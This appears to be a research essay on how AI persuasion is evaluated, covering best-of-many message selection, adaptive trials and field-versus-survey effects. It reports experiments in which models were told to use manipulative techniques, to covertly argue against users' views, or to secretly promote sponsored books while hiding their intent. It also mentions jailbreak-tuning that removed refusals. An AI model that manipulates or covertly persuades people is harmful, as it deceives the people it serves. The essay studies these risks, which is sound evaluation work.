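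A trained selector could replace the human readers, and the calculations would then take as little effort as those for harmful answers. But they would estimate the tail of the selector's scores, which may include messages that score well but persuade nobody.

Persuasion evaluators also have less need to extrapolate than a company whose model answers billions of requests, which can't all be tested beforehand. A sender who wants one good message might generate a hundred or a thousand drafts, and an evaluator can generate just as many. The evaluator is short of readers, though, so it makes more sense to use them better than to forecast how persuasive unwritten messages would be.

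### Moving participants toward promising messages

An experiment can give some messages fewer readers than others. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by no longer sampling from requests that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous. A persuasion experiment can likewise stop showing readers messages that are unlikely to be among the most persuasive.

In *Adaptive Experimental Design*, Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green explain Thompson sampling, a common way to assign more participants to the options that look best. Researchers divide participants into batches and split the first batch evenly among the options. After each batch, they calculate the probability that each option is the best and assign the next batch in those proportions. A message with a 60 percent chance of being best gets 60 percent of the next batch.

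In simulated experiments with nine options and 1,000 participants, the adaptive design picked the best option more often than a design with equal groups. When the best option succeeded 20 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, the adaptive design picked it in 97 percent of simulations, compared with 91 percent for equal groups. When one of the other options succeeded 18 percent of the time, those rates fell to 72 and 64 percent. When the best option was only one percentage point ahead of the rest, the adaptive design picked it in just 19 percent of simulations and equal groups in 18 percent.

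A test of ballot wording with 1,000 real participants had similar results. One wording about union membership laws soon pulled ahead and ended up with 721 readers, while several wordings about the minimum wage did about equally well.

Thompson sampling can also concentrate on one option too early. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) notes that methods of this type lack the statistical power to identify the best option at the end of a trial, since they stop collecting evidence about its rivals. It proposes giving some participants the option that currently looks best and the rest its strongest challenger. An ordinary adaptive trial would also assign too few participants to the control group, because doing nothing rarely looks like the best option. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore use a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading group.

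Adaptive experiments can also give biased estimates if opinions change while they run. If support for a policy is rising for unrelated reasons, the leading message looks better than it is, because it gets most of its readers late, when everyone is more favourable. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* recommends assigning some participants evenly in every batch and weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability that the participant was assigned that message.

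For a thousand messages, even a crude two-stage design needs far fewer readers than a single-stage one. The table assumes a normal distribution with the usual μ and τ, and a standard deviation of 30 points. The apparent effect in the second row is calculated from second-stage readers only, and all figures exclude error in the control group.

| Design for 1,000 messages | Readers | Apparent effect of the winner | Expected true effect |
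|---|---|---|---|
| 60 readers each | 60,000 | 22.5 pp | 13.1 pp |
| 30 readers each, then 300 more for each of the best 100 | 60,000 | about 17.6 pp | about 15.4 pp |
| 900 readers each | 900,000 | 17.3 pp | 16.4 pp |

The two-stage design comes within about 1 percentage point of the largest experiment's result with one-fifteenth as many readers. An exceptional message, with a true effect of 20 percentage points, would pass the first stage about 86 percent of the time.

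How many messages to test depends on the shape of the tail. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same choice for companies testing new ideas. It found that a few large experiments are best if most of the gains come from typical ideas, and many small ones are best if the gains come from rare, unpredictable successes. An evaluator who suspects that a model occasionally writes an exceptionally persuasive message should therefore test more messages in the first stage, with fewer readers for each.

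### Retesting the winner

None of these designs removes the winner's curse. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* illustrates this with two options that each have a true success rate of 50 percent, in a small trial where luck decides the winner. The leading option's observed success rate averages 71 percent with adaptive assignment and 75 percent with equal assignment.

Retesting the winner on new people corrects for this. Offer-Westort and colleagues describe a simple version, in which half the participants try all the options and the other half then see either the first half's winner or the control condition. If the evaluator calculates the effect from the second half alone, the winner's luck in the first half can't affect it. Adding the first half's answers would make the estimate more precise but bring back some of the bias.

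A retest needs far fewer participants than the search. With 1,800 new readers and a new control group of 1,800, the standard error is 1 pp. If the model wrote a message with a true effect of 20 pp and the search found it, the retest will show about 20 pp, regardless of what a bell curve would have predicted.

The evaluator must choose one message before the retest. Retesting the top ten and reporting the highest result would again favor messages that scored well by chance, although the average of all ten would still be a fair estimate for that group.

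The retest gives the effect of the best message found in this search. The true best of the thousand may be better, and so may a message the model writes later. Even if selection were perfect, the best of a new thousand messages would typically differ from the best of the old thousand by a percentage point or two. The choice of issue probably matters more, given the spread of 2.32 pp across issues. An evaluator who can recruit 36,000 people for retests would therefore learn more by running separate searches on ten issues and retesting each winner on 3,600 people than by retesting a single winner on all 36,000.

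## What published evaluations of AI persuasion report

Most published evaluations of AI persuasion measure an average shift in opinion, the share of people who took some action, or how often a model's text beats a human's. Nearly all of these numbers are averages over a model's outputs, including some that don't look like averages. Most evaluations don't search for a model's best message and then retest it, which would show what a careful sender could achieve.

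### The average AI conversation against the best humans

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated one of ten UK policy stances, chatted by text with an AI model or a human, and rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people who they were chatting with.

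The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten stances themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Another group was canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

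| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with the control group (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others from all three together.

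This comparison sets people picked for their skill against an average over several models and all their conversations. The result is more impressive for that, because an ordinary AI conversation was more persuasive than those of very good humans, but it leaves open how persuasive the AI's best conversations were. The AI figure also reflects some selection, since the models followed instructions to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

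Hackenburg and colleagues did estimate how much the human persuaders varied. Persuaders of the same class differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points when all classes were pooled. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average. That estimate was shrunk toward the mean, so it may understate how far the best human stood out. Even so, the researchers estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that a new persuader from any of these classes would beat the AI average.

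The tournament's top performers did 2.5 pp better than random laypeople. If random laypeople differ by 0.7 pp, picking the top tenth without error would gain only about 1.2 pp. The top performers' practice and larger bonuses probably account for some of the remaining difference.

Each of these human estimates is an average over roughly 8 to 25 conversations. The matching AI figure would be the average for one model with one set of instructions. The researchers show averages for six models but do not estimate how much persuasive effect varies across a single model's conversations.

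The AI's average effect also depends on the format. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The same model could be much less persuasive on a platform that only allows short messages.

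Among people who at first opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the class of persuader. The AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move. Across the ten issues, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

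The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in their earlier experiments, so the 21.3 pence is the average effect of a model selected for its performance. They measured this effect on new people, so the winner's curse does not inflate the estimate.

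They also split the AI's advantage into two parts. The share of people persuaded to give something was 6.0 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because the two groups of donors are different kinds of people. Those who gave only because an AI had asked may have been more or less generous than the rest.

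The researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026. Among those who answered about the policy stances, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

### Differences between studies and between models

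The published version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, seems to contradict the experiments with experts. It combines 12 comparisons of language models with humans, drawn from seven papers and covering 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

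The studies behind this average disagree by more than sampling noise would explain. I², which estimates the share of the variation between results that reflects true differences, was 76 percent. I² also rises with the size of the studies, so it does not measure how large those differences are. A prediction interval would, but the meta-analysis does not give one. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the standard deviation of true differences at about 0.1 and the prediction interval at about −0.2 to 0.25. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a new study of the same kind could find anything from a 5 pp advantage for humans to a 6 pp advantage for the model.

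On the same assumption, the 8.2 pp lead over random laypeople is about 0.33 standard deviations, which is outside that interval. The most likely reason is that the new experiments differed from those in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis's literature search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven used a single message instead of a conversation. Its average is best read as describing older models.

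The researchers tried to explain the differences between studies by the model, the topic and the format. When they analyzed format alone, it made almost no difference: single messages were 0.05 standard deviations less persuasive than conversations. When they analyzed all the factors together, the gap grew to 0.49. This tenfold change is a reason to be wary of the combined analysis, which fits five factors to only 12 results, and the researchers caution that it may overfit.

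Each study contributes only one average for the model and one for the humans, so even a perfect explanation of why the studies differ would not show how persuasive a model's best outputs are. The standard deviation of 0.1 describes variation between studies, and the spread across messages could be much smaller or larger.

Comparisons between models also use averages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first and Grok 4 last, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 close together in between. The order was mostly the same on both issues, immigration and the minimum wage, but the size of the effect was less stable. Claude Sonnet 4's effect was about 40 percent larger on immigration than on the minimum wage.

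Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found no significant differences between models in an experiment on book choice. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Merely listing the sponsored books first in the chat had little effect.

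When the chatbot's recommendations carried a "Sponsored" label and a warning, 55.5 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and hardly anyone could identify which books it was promoting.

Because the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, these averages limit how many individuals the chatbot could have swayed. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time with the persuasive chatbot and 22.4 percent with the search engine, so between 38.8 and 61.2 percent of people would choose one with the chatbot but not with the search engine. These limits are much tighter than researchers can usually put on changes of opinion. The stakes were low, however, since most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had picked.

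The main result is an average over five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 25 combinations of model and condition had only about 80 participants, so the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 15 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues could easily have missed a difference that would matter to a retailer.

### A percentile among human writers

Laboratories have often compared models with human writers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a report on safety tests of its o1 model, describes a test using posts from the debate forum Change My View. OpenAI's models wrote replies, and human graders rated the persuasiveness of these and existing human replies from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 scores in all. OpenAI reported that its models were in the top 80 to 90 percent of humans. Its *o3-mini System Card* gives the same range for o3-mini.

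"Percentile" here has the unusual meaning of the chance that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. This is the same as ranking each model reply among the human replies and averaging the ranks. Because it is an average, the best replies of a model at the 85th percentile can be very good or quite ordinary.

The table shows two invented models. The persuasiveness of all replies follows a bell curve, and human replies average 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

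| | Human replies | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of beating a random human reply | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Share better than 95% of human replies | 5% | 3% | 43% |
| Expected best of 100 | 75 | 68 | 90 |

Models X and Y would get the same score in OpenAI's test, even though the best of a hundred replies by model X would be worse than the best of a hundred human replies, and the best of a hundred by model Y would be far better. An evaluator would have to report the quantiles of each model's own replies to tell the two models apart.

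Grading errors also affect the percentile. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 10, model X would beat a random human reply only 73 percent of the time. OpenAI said it would consider performance above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman, but a model needs a larger true advantage to reach that level when the graders are less reliable. The graders also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their minds.

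In OpenAI's other test with human judges, people chose which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. In the first card, o1 won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and in the second it won 53.3 percent. The versions may have differed, but results this close to even are weak evidence about which model is more persuasive on average, and no evidence about which model's best message is more persuasive.

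### Many attempts at code, one at persuasion

OpenAI does report best-of-many results for other skills. It gave a model 128 attempts at each programming problem from its own job interviews and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. It scored machine-learning competitions the same way, with up to ten attempts at each, and o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37 percent of them.

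OpenAI counts 128 attempts on the interview problems because they come with automatic tests. A programmer can test every attempt and submit one that passes, so the selector accuracy is effectively 1. The lack of such a test for persuasive messages is a fair reason not to assume perfect selection, but it doesn't justify assuming no selection at all.

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), Anthropic tested its models on 56 claims about new policy issues, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions. For each claim, each model wrote an argument of about 250 words under each of four prompts. The first prompt asked for a compelling case, the second for expert rhetoric and the third for logical reasoning, and the fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Participants rated their support for a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading an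 argument. Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those of human writers who were not experts in persuasion.

Anthropic averaged the results over the four prompts. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, so the average understates how persuasive the model could be for a dishonest user who used only that prompt. The average describes a user who picks prompts at random, which few people trying to persuade would do.

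The design could have shown more about the best arguments. Only three people rated each argument, too few to identify the best one, but each model wrote 224 arguments. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, these data would estimate the spread of true effects to within about 0.13 points, by the approximation given earlier for experiments with many messages. That spread would include differences between the claims being argued. Anthropic released the data but reported only averages and a chart of how individual ratings changed, in which most people moved by one point or not at all.

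Its control condition was weaker. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. People rarely change their minds about such facts, so the control does not measure how much opinions on unfamiliar policy questions would have changed anyway.

### Risk thresholds and the tests behind them

Laboratories use such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, once covered persuasion. The company rated o1 and o3-mini "Medium" for persuasion because they wrote about as persuasively as humans but did not outperform top human writers. Like the experiments with debaters, this compares a model's average performance with that of the most persuasive humans.

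The blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the highest level, "Critical", applied to a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. That threshold concerns the people who are hardest to persuade, so neither an average shift of 10 points nor a percentile among forum writers can show whether a model meets it. A direct test would have to find that close to 100 percent of people act as the model urges.

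In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on the grounds that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company will handle persuasion risks through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, and thezvi found the reasoning unconvincing, arguing that the company is still responsible even if society needs to respond.

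The disagreement is partly about which outcome matters. Other institutions can respond to a small average shift across many people, and the harm from one model may never look severe. The case for keeping a severe-risk threshold is much stronger if a model might convince almost anyone to act against their interests. The average effects in published experiments are far below that level of persuasion, but few of those experiments were designed to look for it.

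*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation as part of its Frontier Safety Framework. The researchers recruited 10,101 people for nine studies. Participants gave their view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model or read a set of cards. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two conditions, but told it to use manipulative techniques in only one of them.

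The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after talking to the model by the odds after reading the cards. An odds ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 10 to 18 percent or from 50 to 67 percent, so without the starting rate it doesn't show how many more people changed their minds. Because the cards also argued for one side, the ratio measures how much more persuasive the model was than a one-sided text, which is less than its whole effect.

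One outcome was whether people who had disagreed with the model's goal crossed the midpoint of a 0 to 100 scale. A move from 45 to 55 counts, but a move from 5 to 45 does not, even though it is four times as large. The measure is useful for decisions such as votes, but it can miss the largest changes.

The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy when explicitly told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when not explicitly told to. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy views. On health, the version without explicit instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to find the most persuasive replies.

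### Willingness to persuade

FAR.AI, a research organization, measures whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to conspiracy theories and violent crime. The model under test talks to a second model playing the user, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

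The evaluation has no human participants, so the researchers can study topics that would be unethical to test on people. It measures how often the model tries to persuade, not whether anyone would believe it, so a weak argument for a crime counts the same as a strong one.

All the models argued for harmless claims, and many also argued for harmful ones. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 percent of the time on clearly harmful topics. After jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

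The follow-up by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer models had moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics less than 10 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90 percent when it was set to do little reasoning before answering, and about 25 percent when it was set to do a lot.

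A low compliance rate may offer less protection than it seems to. If a model complies with a given request 5 percent of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance that it will comply at least once. But a rate of 5 percent across topics could mean that the model always argues for a few of them and never for the rest, in which case repeating a refused request would not help. Researchers can distinguish these cases by repeating the request for each topic many times.

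Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google's reading of its results. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the error bars were too wide for even a doubling to be significant. They think the newer model is most likely more effective. The estimates lean that way, but the wide error bars make them weak evidence for either view. Because the experiment was too imprecise to detect a doubling of the average effect, it also could not measure the upper tail.

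Many automated tests combine a model's willingness to persuade and its success at persuading in one score. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. The tests included two from OpenAI's system cards, in which a model tries to talk another model into donating money or saying a secret word. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt.

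Seven different models came first across the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter, and agreement also seemed to depend on the kind of task. Rankings from tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but rankings from tests of manipulation didn't agree with those or with one another.

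Refusals can lower a model's average persuasive effect without lowering its upper tail. Suppose one model refuses 80 percent of requests and shifts opinion by 10 pp when it complies, while another never refuses and always shifts opinion by 2 pp. Both average 2 pp, but a user who can get around the first model's refusals will find it five times as persuasive as the second. Reporting the refusal rate and the effect among completed attempts separately would reveal the difference, unless the model refuses mainly the requests on which it would persuade best.

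### Manipulation under European rules

These measurement choices now have regulatory consequences. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary companion to its AI Act. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the code lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Their results suggest that a provider's choice of test could largely determine how its model ranks.

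The Act bans certain manipulative practices if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that experiments cannot ethically cause such harm. In their studies, participants could give up part of a bonus of about three dollars, believing that it would go to a civic group or pay for a trial of a supplement. A regulator assessing significant harm therefore has to extrapolate from mild outcomes to severe ones, and from average outputs to the most persuasive ones.

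Better elicitation, meaning more effort to bring out what a model can do, would shorten the second step. OpenAI warns in the o3-mini system card that its results are probably lower bounds, because extra software or better elicitation could substantially improve performance. For persuasion, that software could include a selector that picks the best of many drafts, but neither system card describes a persuasion test that used one.

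## Whether differences found in experiments survive in ordinary life

Participants in a persuasion experiment read the message because researchers pay them to, and they usually give their opinion minutes later. Outside the experiment, most people ignore political messages, forget much of what they read, and hear the other side. The message that did best in a survey may no longer have more effect than the others by the time people vote or spend money. If so, we learn little about a model's influence in ordinary life by measuring how persuasive its best messages are in a survey.

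The objection that differences found in experiments may not survive in ordinary life combines three claims that need separate evidence. In ordinary life, the average effect may be smaller, the spread of effects across messages may shrink by more or less than the average does, and the messages may rank in a different order. A smaller average doesn't by itself make choosing among messages pointless, because the best message could still be twice as persuasive as the typical one.

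### From survey effects to field effects

The formula for best-of-N selection needs one more term to cover ordinary life. Let μ_F be the average true effect of the messages in the field, τ_F their spread there, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the messages' true effects in a survey and in the field. Then

expected field effect of the chosen message = μ_F + r × ρ × τ_F × c(N).

Here r is still the correlation between the selector's scores and the true effects in a survey. The two correlations multiply because a difference of one standard deviation in survey effects predicts a difference of only ρ standard deviations in field effects. If r is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the selector's accuracy in the field is 0.4. This assumes that the selector's scores contain no information about field effects beyond what a survey would show.

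The table applies the formula to 100 model-written messages and a selector with an r of 0.8. The field figures are invented.

| Setting | Average (pp) | Spread (pp) | ρ | Chosen message (pp) | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.77 | 3.42 | 1 | 12.6 | ×2.2 |
| Average and spread fall to a tenth, same order | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.26 | ×2.2 |
| Average and spread fall to a tenth, order partly changes | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.92 | ×1.6 |
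| Spread falls to a twentieth, order partly changes | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.75 | ×1.3 |
| Spread falls only to a fifth, order partly changes | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 1.26 | ×2.2 |

In their campaign simulations, Hewitt and colleagues assume that the average effect and the spread of effects shrink by the same proportion. This would be true if one person in ten paid attention to each message and responded as people do in a survey. Every effect would then be a tenth as large, and the messages' ranking would stay the same. Forgetting would have the same result if it removed the same share of every effect.

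Some messages get more attention than others. If attention has a standard deviation as large as its mean and is unrelated to how persuasive a message is, the correlation between survey and field effects falls to 0.45. A sender who chooses by survey results still gains as much, relative to the average, as when every message gets equal attention, because the field effects are also more spread out (τ_F is 1.3 times μ_F, compared with 0.59 times in the survey). A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that survey tests are useless. The tests would fail if people tended to avoid the messages that persuade best in surveys.

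### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The most direct evidence on the average effect comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups.

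For eight weeks from 5 August 2026, 1,422 participants used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 participants used the chatbot without this instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of this second group to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, of the kind most experiments use, during the final survey. Of those 632, 514 answered the survey.

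| Effect in the intended direction | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no (95% interval) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of a single overt conversation, although the researchers had tried to maximize its chance to persuade. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 percent had encountered it, but the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent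 of the group's conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did after an overt conversation, the average shift across the whole group would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual result. The researchers estimate that the chatbot moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weak effect on those reached for a factor of about five.

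The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about universal basic income (UBI) per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Their effects had also had time to fade. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations. These people were not a random group, so that comparison is only suggestive. Repetition did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

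This is strong evidence that the average effect shrinks when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. It gives no evidence about how much the effect varies across messages, because the researchers tested only one instruction on one issue, with versions for and against UBI. They also reported no quantiles. The small average limits how many people could have moved far. If nobody moved in the wrong direction, at most 5 percent of the covert group moved by a full point on the five-point scale, or about 10 percent at the upper end of the confidence interval. For the overt conversation, the same calculation gives a limit of 49 percent.

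### Campaigns in real elections

Researchers found small persuasive effects in the field long before chatbots. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect of these methods on which candidate people choose in a US general election is zero.

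Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. In general elections, contact many months before the vote often worked at first, but the effect disappeared by election day, and the same methods usually did nothing when campaigns used them later. They think that by then most voters have already heard the arguments they care about. UBI is closer to a ballot measure in this respect, so a covert chatbot might achieve even less in a presidential race than it would on UBI.

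Proportional shrinkage is hard to assume when the average effect is zero, because the spread would then be zero too and no message would be worth choosing. The average would also be zero if some messages won votes and others lost them. In that case, with a spread of 0.5 pp and a field accuracy of 0.4, the message picked as the best of a hundred would still gain 0.5 pp. Kalla and Broockman leave this open, saying that campaigns might yet develop more persuasive messages.

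Some differences between people reportedly do survive in ordinary life. The organization behind the nine new experiments ran large trials early in the campaign to find voters who responded, then concentrated on them, apparently with success. This worked only in some elections, and the responsive groups were hard to predict beforehand.

One criticism of such studies is that they test too small a dose. A pollster compared them to testing whether a single potato chip affects people's health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues tested a far larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. A left-leaning organization spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states in 2020. The experiment covered 2 million voters, and those in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each.

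The ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to 0.17. They raised turnout by 0.4 points among people whom a model classed as leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those classed as leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap is only just statistically significant. The near-zero average therefore probably hid effects in opposite directions, which is consistent with the argument for looking beyond averages, but both effects were under half a point.

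Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe whom people voted for, so the ads may have changed some votes without changing turnout. They also measured only the effect of the campaign as a whole, so a few strong ads among many weak ones would have produced the same result as many mediocre ones.

### How much of an effect lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 of the original 9 percentage points. The follow-up covered only one of the study's 19 models, so it can't show whether the most persuasive models also had the most lasting effects.

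Persuasive effects seem to fade more slowly over time. In the September 2026 follow-up to the experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 15 percent of the AI's effect on policy views remained after a median of ten months. If only 40 percent of the effect had remained from each month to the next, almost none would have been left by then.

The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points over those ten months. Relative to the humans' effect, the lead grew, because only about 5 percent of that effect remained. This ratio is very uncertain because the effects are so close to zero.

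Velez and colleagues saw similar fading in a pilot on their own platform. They instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss the subject. The one-sided instruction shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. Two beliefs moved equally at first. After eight weeks, the effect was 0.105 on the belief that scientists consider social media harmful and 0.070 on the belief that too much of it harms young people. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance.

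The researchers had planned another survey about UBI four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted. Comparing the overt and covert effects is somewhat unfair, because the overt effect was fresh when measured and the covert effect had partly faded. If 40 percent of the overt effect remained after a month, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

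### Whether the order stays the same

To measure ρ directly, researchers would need to test the same large set of messages both in a survey and in the field. None of the field experiments above did this, so the 0.5 in the table is only an illustration. The available evidence comes from smaller changes of setting or from comparisons between two or three options.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In the policy-ad tests that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again six months later, though both tests were surveys. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the study with debaters and canvassers, found that the AI beat the canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising real donations, so the order was the same for a stated opinion and an action. But this compares only two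 persuaders, whose averages were far apart. It is weak evidence that the order would also hold among a hundred drafts by one model, whose effects are much closer together.

In the eight-week experiment, the audience that moved further under overt persuasion moved less under covert persuasion. After the overt conversation, people who had supported UBI moved by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for people who had opposed it. Under covert persuasion, supporters moved by 0.022 and opponents by 0.057. Someone who used the overt result to decide whom to persuade covertly would therefore have picked the group that moved less. The covert difference could be chance, since its standard error is perhaps 0.04. But there is also a plausible reason for it, which is that the chatbot could slip in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it. Participants who heard the case for UBI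 had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for the rest.

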